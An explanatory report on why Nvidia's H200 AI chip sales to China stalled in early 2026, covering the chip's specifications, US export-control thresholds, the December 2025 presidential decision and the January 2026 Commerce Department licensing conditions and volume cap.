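# Nvidia H200 sales to China: why they stalled over US license conditions in February 2026

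## The H200 and how the United States licensed AI chip exports to China

The H200 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence, designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It is the most capable chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Nvidia needs a US government license to ship it to China, and until January 2026 US policy was to refuse one. President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department eased its licensing rule a month later, but Nvidia sold none there through February 2026. Limited deliveries came later in the year, and Nvidia halted shipments in November 2026. Events had taken a similar course in 2025 with a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, which the United States banned and then allowed, and which China then refused.

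### Where the H200 stands among Nvidia's chips

AI developers use chips like the H200 for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer queries. Performance at either job depends mostly on how many calculations the chip completes per second and on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that training needs plenty of both. For inference, bandwidth often matters more than calculating speed.

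Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, describes it as essentially a version of the H100 with more memory. The H100 is the Hopper chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Both chips have the same processor die and so calculate equally fast, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five stacks of an older type.

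The H20 is also a Hopper chip, which Nvidia slowed down so it could sell it in China. The H20 figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, and those for the two Blackwell versions come from Nvidia's engineering blog. The last column shows the speed rating that US regulators use, calculated from the makers' figures.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Regulators' rating (TPP) |
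|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,368 |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about 15,800 |
| Blackwell | 5,000 trillion | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | about 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 5,000 trillion | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 60,000 |

The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20 but has only 20 percent more memory bandwidth. That made the H20 a poor chip for training but a rather good one for inference. When Nvidia was preparing its chips for China, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* reported that one of them ran large language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. That chip must have been the H20, because it was the only one with enough memory to do so.

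How far the H200 trails Blackwell depends on the measure used. Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better at inference. Khan and colleagues object that this figure compares Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst, and that it measures performance per chip when buyers care about performance per dollar. They estimate that the H200 delivers about 70 percent of the B300's training performance per dollar, so a Chinese lab could match an American training supercomputer by spending roughly 50 percent more.

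That estimate is based on the assumption that 8-bit arithmetic is standard, but Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot. If labs learned to train with 4-bit numbers, the H200 would fall to about a fifth of the B300's value for money, by Khan and colleagues' figures. In December 2025 they knew of no leading lab that did so at scale. By their count, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. So the H200 was a generation old but still in heavy use. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, did not plan to match it before the end of 2027.

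### Total processing performance

Regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A chip can usually run faster at lower precision. The H200, for example, works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the length offsets this difference, so a manufacturer cannot lower the rating by quoting the chip's speed in a slower format.

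The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. BIS printed it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each such step as two operations. TPP can therefore be calculated by multiplying the speed on a data sheet by the bit length. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts, so the B300's rating is based on its 4-bit speed. In the bureau's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800.

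The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, below the 21,000 limit for easier treatment under the rule of January 2026. BIS calculates TPP from a chip's speed without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to the servers that house these chips, lists the H200's 16-bit speed as 990 trillion operations per second without sparsity and 1,979 trillion with it. The first figure gives a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* uses the slightly more exact 989.5 and arrives at 15,832. Nvidia's data sheet shows the speed with sparsity, which would give a TPP of nearly 31,700 and put the chip over the limit.

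BIS places data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its most tightly controlled class. That class also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimeters. A second controlled class covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. McGuire writes that the chip exceeds the permitted maximum nine or ten times over, as do Khan and colleagues, apparently because they count from 1,600.

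### What a license is, and how officials decide

An export license is the US government's permission for a named exporter to ship stated goods to a named customer. BIS issues it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, after Commerce and other departments review the application. BIS can attach license conditions, which are duties beyond those the general rule imposes on everyone. Even with a license, the customer must still choose to order the chips, Nvidia must choose to ship them, and the Chinese government must separately allow them into the country.

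BIS publishes in advance the policy it will use to review export license applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no lean toward refusal. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Under case-by-case review, officials can still refuse an application or approve it on conditions that the exporter or its customer will not accept.

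### The controls from October 2022

The modern controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some of the machinery for making the chips. According to McGuire, any chip at least as capable as the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, was off limits.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS gave military reasons for the controls. It said that models trained on such chips could help design nuclear and other advanced weapons and improve high-tech surveillance, and that China was seeking the chips in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. McGuire describes a broader goal of preserving the American lead in AI by keeping China short of computing power in general. Checking who uses the chips might be enough to keep them from the Chinese military, but it would not limit China's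 total computing power, for which only the number of chips matters. The US government has never quite chosen between these goals. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, still called it an unresolved ambiguity whether the controls should cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or just shape the conditions under which it grows.

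Nvidia kept selling to China by adapting chips to the rules. One of these was the H800, a Hopper chip less powerful than the H100. In October 2023, BIS replaced the earlier technical test with simpler thresholds based on TPP and density, effective that November. The new rules also set a presumption of denial for license applications to export to Macau or to countries in Country Group D:5, a restricted list that includes China. Applications for most other destinations that required a license had a presumption of approval, but a company headquartered in China could not qualify for it by taking delivery abroad.

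Industry had objected to the 2022 rule on several grounds. The most lasting objection came from a constituent of a member of Congress, who passed it on to BIS. The constituent warned that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. It defended its haste more firmly, arguing that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers that long to stockpile.

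Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and Nvidia also had to keep its density under 3.2. The thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia kept that high. In December 2024 the US government restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor, when it is sold on its own. The memory in an H200 is therefore barred from China as a separate product.

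### The H20 in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best in the world. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes two opposite reactions in Washington. Some concluded that chip controls had failed, since a Chinese lab had caught up in spite of them. Others pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, and wanted the controls extended to inference chips like the H20. The second group prevailed for a while when the Trump administration banned H20 exports in April. ECIPE's *Nvidia in Chinese Market* suggests that DeepSeek's success probably added to the pressure for a ban, because the H20's ample memory suited the large-scale inference that such a model needs.

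The ban lasted about three months. Nvidia lobbied against it and announced in July that Washington had lifted it. By August the chips were on sale again, with the US government taking a 15 percent share. Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed the change as one of the biggest recent reversals in American technology policy. Nvidia still needed a license to ship the H20, and Khan and colleagues wrote in December that the government had approved only limited quantities.

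The Chinese government then became the obstacle to sales. Chinese officials were already playing down their interest in August, and over the following months regulators banned imports of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, apparently to push Chinese companies toward domestic chips. Dependence on American chips was also a concern. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's study of the Chinese debate, found commentators citing the H20 as the clearest proof that China could suddenly lose access to chips it had been allowed to buy.

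McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining move to get something better out of Washington, because China makes so few AI chips that even H20s would have helped. The shortage is real, and refusing the chips on principle would prolong it. But a government that expected another ban might accept that, and April had given Beijing good reason to expect one. McGuire's reading can at least be tested, since it implies that Beijing would let in a better chip once Washington offered one.

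### November 2025

The better chip first discussed that autumn was the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to China. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) rated it at half the performance of a B300 for half the price. Its TPP would be about 30,000, almost twice the H200's. Trump rejected the idea in November and said that the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself.

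Under the 2023 rule, Nvidia still needed a license to sell the H200 to China, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. People who tried to evade the rule risked prison. On 20 November the Justice Department announced arrests in a smuggling case whose intercepted shipments included 50 H200s. The next day Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim cited both the arrests and the reports in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on 3 December. They argued that his department should not approve the sale of chips that the government was prosecuting people for smuggling.

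## December 2025: Trump allows H200 sales for a 25 percent share

### From Blackwell to the H200

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first asked Trump for permission to sell Blackwell chips. The request became urgent shortly before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reports that Trump wanted to discuss the request with Xi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump that the sales would threaten national security. Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also opposed them, and Trump did not raise the request with Xi.

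The two leaders agreed to a trade truce. China had been using its control of rare earths, minerals needed for many high-tech products, as leverage against American tariffs and export controls. Under the terms listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend its newest rare earth controls and drop its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The published terms did not include AI chips such as the H200. The truce still made a sale easier to contemplate, and The Star's *US mulls letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China* (2025) linked the two.

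Nvidia had already given Chinese customers samples of the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip. Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) cited a person familiar with the Chinese market who thought Beijing would still consider the B30A, although the H20 no longer held much appeal. But on 4 November the White House press secretary said the administration was not interested in selling the most advanced Blackwell chip to China "at this time", as quoted by The Wire China. Within days federal agencies learned that the reduced version would not get a license either, according to investingLive's *US blocks Nvidia’s scaled-down AI chip sales to China despite Trump hints* (2025).

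Officials then discussed allowing H200 sales to China, though Bloomberg reported on 21 November that the talks were early and might come to nothing (*Trump Team Floats Idea of Selling Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025). On 3 December, Huang was in Washington to meet Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports what he said publicly that day. He supported export controls and wanted American companies to get the best chips first, but said Nvidia could no longer offer China degraded chips because "they won't accept that". Asked whether Beijing would accept the H200, he told reporters "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025).

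Senator Mike Rounds found the discussion healthy. John Kennedy, another Republican on the committee, skipped it because he did not consider Huang an objective source on whether Nvidia should sell chips to China. Nvidia had more success with legislation that week, when lawmakers kept the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

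### The announcement of 8 December

Trump announced the decision on Truth Social on Monday 8 December, after Semafor had reported it. He said Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries, under conditions that protected national security. The government would receive 25 percent of the sales, up from the 15 percent it had arranged for the H20 in August. The Commerce Department was finalizing the details, and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers. The decision excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. Trump said he had informed Xi, who "responded positively".

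ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) noted that Trump had not said how many chips Nvidia could sell or under what conditions. A White House official said the government would collect its share as an import tax when the chips passed through the United States for a security review. Trump's post changed no regulation, so the presumption of denial stayed in place until January.

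The fullest account of the deliberations comes from one unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). According to this person, officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market with them to overwhelm Huawei. Allowing H200 sales was a compromise that would keep the newest chips exclusive to American buyers, which officials estimated was worth an 18-month advantage.

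### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, had been making the central argument since the summer. In July, while defending sales of the H20, he said that the United States should not sell China its best chips but should compete with Huawei for market share (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). After Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20, some in the White House concluded that Huawei had gained a protected market. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they hoped the H200 would be good enough for China to let in.

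Sales to Chinese companies were supposed to hurt Huawei in two ways. Huawei would lose a sale each time Alibaba or Tencent bought an H200, leaving it with less money for research. Chinese developers would also keep writing programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so Huawei would miss out on customers who could help it improve its own software. White House officials said in *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips* (Albergotti, 2025) that they meant to keep issuing licenses that would leave Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art and so "hooked" on American technology. Under that policy, the permitted chip would get better every year or two, and Blackwell would presumably qualify in time.

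Nvidia argued that the controls had failed. Huang said they had not slowed Chinese progress, and the company said three years of them had strengthened its foreign competitors and cost American taxpayers billions of dollars. Huang put the Chinese data-center market at $50 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the H200 could bring Nvidia $10 billion a year. The government's 25 percent share of that would be $2.5 billion.

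The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes, defended the decision by pointing out that the United States had for decades let its rivals buy technology somewhat behind the leading edge, and had raised the limit as the technology advanced. Thompson thought the existing controls cost Nvidia revenue and gave everyone in China a reason to replace it, without stopping Huawei from building systems that could train large models.

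The White House's reassurances were hard to reconcile with its aims, however. Officials said that too few H200s would go to China to help Chinese companies compete with American cloud providers abroad. But so few chips would not take much business from Huawei or keep many developers on CUDA either. In December, nobody had published a figure for how many H200s would be sold.

### How strong is Huawei?

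Trump's decision rested partly on an assessment that Huawei was already a close competitor. According to Bloomberg's source, officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, with Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips, and found that the two systems performed equally well. They also believed Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. In June, the US government had estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips.

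John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, disputed both points in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December. He accepted that the CloudMatrix outperforms the NVL72 as a single system, but argued that it needs more than five times as many chips, which China is short of. He also cited a finding by the research firm TechInsights that the key components of the 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company in violation of US export controls. Because the Commerce Department had cracked down on that supply, Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, or perhaps at all.

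McGuire tried to quantify the shortage. He assumed that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026, at the high end of public estimates. Nvidia would make 6.75 million, most of them far more powerful. Even if Huawei made two million, he calculated, it would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. He also noted that the two chips Huawei planned to release in 2026 had lower speed ratings than the 910C, which may mean that its Chinese manufacturer was struggling.

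The White House's case was stronger on the quality of Huawei's chips than on how many Huawei could make. The Institute for Progress calculates that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, a real but not enormous lead. The gap is probably wider in use, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as the H100. As for production, nobody outside Huawei knows how many TSMC-made dies it has left, so output could have jumped in 2026, but SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei was limited more by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory than by a shortage of dies. Even if Huawei did make three million 910Cs, their combined computing power would be less than a tenth of Nvidia's on McGuire's figures.

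The market-share argument is weaker if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, because Nvidia's sales then take nothing from Huawei and the H200s only add to China's total. The Institute for Progress expected this outcome. Beijing could also guarantee Huawei's sales by decree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese government had already signaled it would force customers to keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips filling the gaps.

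The CUDA argument is stronger, because a developer with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. The Institute for Progress concedes that a total ban could in theory lead Beijing to give more Huawei chips to expert labs like DeepSeek, which would help improve that software. But it argues that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, even when this led to a failed training run, and that better software would help Huawei little without more chips.

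Sacks had doubts within days. On 12 December he told Bloomberg that China was "rejecting our chips", apparently because it wanted semiconductor independence. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* quotes him as saying that the plan was to take market share from Huawei with "lagging" chips, and that the Chinese government had figured this out. He was relying on a news article he had seen that day, and Beijing had not publicly accepted or refused the H200. If China was rejecting the chips, the plan would fail even if its assumptions about Huawei were correct.

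### How much computing power would China gain?

Opponents of the sales expected the H200 to close much of the gap between American and Chinese computing power. The Institute for Progress published its estimates of the gap on 7 December, the day before the announcement. The estimates compare only the computing power of chips produced in 2026 and depend on whether American labs learn to use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

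| US advantage over China in computing power produced in 2026 | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| H200 exports without a limit | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The ranges in the second row reflect different levels of Chinese demand. The institute took its earlier estimates of Chinese spending on Blackwell chips and assumed the same money would buy 70 percent as much computing power in H200s. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and for some continued smuggling of Blackwells. It also assumed China's own output would be 1 to 2 percent of American output, which is why the advantage without exports is so large.

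McGuire instead supposed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. China would then acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 chips equally and each put its share in one data center, each center would be almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest then operating.

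McGuire estimates that three million H200s would make up only 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. Even with his higher estimate for Huawei, buyers outside China would get about seven times as much computing power from Nvidia as China would get from both companies. That ratio is near the top of the Institute for Progress's 4-bit range and far above the bottom of its 8-bit range. Both analyses find that China would gain a lot, but they disagree on whether it would come close to catching up.

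Both depend on very large sales. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that what mattered was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. It cited the Institute for Progress's view that China would probably buy more than two million in a year without export restrictions. The administration issued the licenses, so it could restrict sales. If it approved only a few hundred thousand chips, McGuire's result would shrink to about a tenth of its size. Some critics of China's military rise expected little lasting effect in any case. James Mulvenon, whose work had helped bring about the 2020 sanctions on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, thought the gains from the sales would probably be "transitory" because Beijing did not want to depend on Nvidia in the long term (The Vibes, *Trump sparks backlash over decision to permit advanced U.S. AI chip sales*, 2025).

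The sales also raised commercial worries. Executives at leading American AI labs told Albergotti that Chinese companies might use H200s to build data centers around the world and undercut American prices. The Institute for Progress said that the H200 and Blackwell need much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, so while those were scarce, making more H200s for China would mean making fewer Blackwells for everyone else.

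### Military use and the smuggling case

Lawmakers and former officials mostly raised concerns about the Chinese military. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under President Obama, called it "a terrible mistake" to trade national security for commercial advantage. Moolenaar said China would use the chips for its military and surveillance, and would copy the technology to destroy Nvidia as a competitor. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

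Nvidia replied that its chips were not weapons, that the customers were all commercial, and that the Commerce Department would vet them. But a commercial customer can also work for the military. In their letter of 3 December, Warren and Kim had cited a Reuters report in which a US official said that DeepSeek was aiding China's armed forces. Vetting could keep chips away from a military laboratory, but it would be less effective against a private company that sold its models to the military.

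Opponents' most quotable evidence came from a Justice Department announcement made on 8 December, hours before Trump's post. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation separate from the case behind the November arrests. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million wired from China.

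Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who had not yet stood trial. The prosecutors alleged that Gong's workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", then prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said they were integral to modern military applications.

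Exporting an H200 without a license remained a crime, so the prosecution did not legally contradict Trump's decision. But the reasoning was embarrassing, as Warren and Kim had already argued after the November arrests. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that legal sales would reach $10 billion a year, more than sixty times the value of everything in the Hsu case.

Seven Democratic senators, including Warren, Kim and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked Lutnick about the contradiction in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on 12 December. They asked whether he agreed with Ganjei's statements and whether he would approve a license for DeepSeek. They also raised what they called the appearance of corruption, citing Huang's personal lobbying and Nvidia's reported donation to Trump's White House ballroom.

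The Democratic senators first asked how many H200s the administration planned to approve, and over what period. They also asked whether other departments had reviewed the decision and what position each had taken, what law allowed the government to charge 25 percent, and how American buyers would get priority if H200s ran short. They gave Lutnick until 19 December to answer. Moolenaar, who praised Trump's AI policy throughout his own letter, asked for a briefing by 15 January on the evidence about Huawei.

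## January 2026: what the Commerce Department's rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posted its rule on 13 January 2026, five weeks after Trump's announcement, and it took effect two days later. BIS issued the rule without first seeking public comment, as export control law permits. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the change in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that export controls should evolve with technology and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Most of the rule sets out those conditions. If an exporter meets them, BIS reviews its application case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial.

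### Which chips qualify

A chip must fall below limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit covers all the working memory attached to the chip, inside or outside its package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving memory out of the package.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | under 21,000 | under 6,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s |
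| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell | about 40,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. AMD's competing MI325X is less than one percent below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set that limit at 21,000 with the MI325X in mind. The B30A, which Trump had rejected in November, would exceed the TPP limit. Weaker chips such as the H100 also qualify.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide for exporters by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that this requirement excludes chips designed solely for export. The H20 was one such chip.

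### The nine certifications

With each application, the exporter must do the following:

1. Report how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, along with the chip's specifications and any changes to them since launch.
2. Certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American users.
3. Show that exports of the chip to China and Macau will stay within 50 percent of the quantity shipped for use in the United States.
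4. Confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, or for blacklisted parties.
5. Submit a description of the Chinese recipient's know-your-customer procedures.
6. List the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
7. Verify that any cloud provider among the recipients will keep barred users out and will not pass on trained models without permission.
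8. Describe the physical security at the recipient's site.
9. Confirm that an independent American laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves.

If an exporter leaves out these certifications, BIS reviews the application under the old presumption of denial. But BIS will accept a promise to supply them before the chips ship.

In *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), Gibson Dunn expected only a small handful of companies to meet these requirements. Nvidia would know how many H200s it had sold across the United States and how TSMC allocated production, but a distributor would not, which favors orders placed directly with Nvidia.

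### Supply for American customers

As part of the second certification, the exporter must show, with supporting data, that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times. The requirement covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a delay to an American order for Blackwells would count.

The exporter must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced manufacturing generation for American users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC is the foundry for the H200. Read literally, the requirement covers other companies' chips as well as the exporter's own, so Nvidia's Chinese orders could not take capacity from AMD or Google chips meant for American buyers.

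The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* traces these requirements to the GAIN AI Act, which lawmakers had left out of the defense bill in December. Exporters would have found them very hard to satisfy in full in 2026. The H200 competes with Blackwell for manufacturing capacity, and the Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. SK Hynix, which controls roughly 60 percent of that market, had sold out through 2026. Memory makers are not foundries, so a memory shortage would presumably count as a delay to American orders rather than a diversion of foundry capacity. Moolenaar raised the shortage in a letter to the Commerce Department the day after BIS posted the rule.

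BIS did not say how to judge whether an export takes chips from American customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a method in March, and its paper *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reaches different answers for chips already in stock and chips yet to be made. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Its recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. IFP therefore finds only weak public evidence that sending the stock to China would deprive American customers. It does not rule this out, because the reported Chinese price of about $27,000 per chip was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American buyers saw online. Under IFP's test, exports would deprive Americans if even one American customer was willing to buy at the Chinese price but could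 not.

Newly produced H200s would need the same type of memory stack as the B200, a Blackwell chip. IFP calculates that if memory makers could not raise output, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay roughly 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the rule would probably block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully, and would address none of the original security concerns if they applied it loosely. IFP's distinction suggests that this contrast is too stark, at least for the supply certification. Nvidia might have been able to certify truthfully several hundred thousand chips from stock, though probably not a large new production run.

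Officials would have trouble checking either claim. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) notes that BIS cannot see foundries' order books. An American company whose order was late could complain, but it would have to link the delay to a Chinese sale, and a foundry has no incentive to report how it allocates capacity. BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the certifications by any methods it considered appropriate. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that BIS was also about to receive at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on who uses advanced chips and for what. That money would help more with tracking buyers than with auditing TSMC's production schedule.

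### The volume cap

In December, senators had asked Lutnick how many H200s the administration planned to approve. The rule does not give a number, but it contains a formula:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both sides of the comparison count only the model named in the application, from the day it first shipped to American customers until the day of the application. Because every H200 has the same TPP, the cap is half the number of H200s that American customers have received. If they have received 2 million at 15,832 TPP each, or about 31.7 billion TPP in total, the cap is about 15.8 billion TPP, or 1 million H200s.

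The 2 million figure used to calculate the cap is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations treats it as an estimate of American purchases, which gives a cap of about 1 million. CNAS treats it as Nvidia's sales to all customers and assumes that 85 percent went to Americans, which gives 1.7 million chips in the United States and a cap of 850,000. IFP's range for the cap is 787,000 to 1 million. Nvidia knows the true figure and must report it to BIS under the first certification.

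Since the cap counts past sales, Nvidia could use all of it at once. The cap also rises as Americans buy more. IAPS expected the combined limit for the H200 and MI325X to grow at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter, then level off as Americans switched to newer chips.

Law firms read the 50 percent cap differently. Covington (2026) describes it as applying to chips exported "under the license", which could let several licenses each use the full cap. Gibson Dunn counts all shipments of the model to China. The regulation refers simply to chips exported to China or Macau, which fits Gibson Dunn's reading better.

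A cap of about 1 million rules out the 3 million H200s that McGuire had imagined for 2026. CNAS estimates, with wide uncertainty, that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year. On that estimate, the permitted H200s and MI325Xs together would still provide more than twice the computing power of China's own output.

Each model also has its own cap, so Nvidia could in principle sell China up to another million H100s. CNAS puts the total for all eligible chips at the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. It expects the administration to approve only the H200 and MI325X, because the accompanying tariff covers only those two and the government would earn nothing from the others.

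The Council on Foreign Relations is more worried about the formula than the number. It estimates that if BIS applied the same 50 percent to Blackwell Ultra systems a year later, China could buy 2.5 million of the chips and install more than eleven times as much computing power in 2027 as it could with domestic chips alone. The rule doesn't commit BIS to this, but it would fit the White House's aim of keeping Chinese buyers about 18 months behind.

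### Military users

Under the fourth certification, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main trade blacklist, or under certain Treasury sanctions. Companies on those lists, and military users generally, must not get remote access to the chips either.

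Morgan Lewis explains that under export control law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely. So if Nvidia saw clear signs that a customer worked for the military, a signed denial from the customer would not protect Nvidia.

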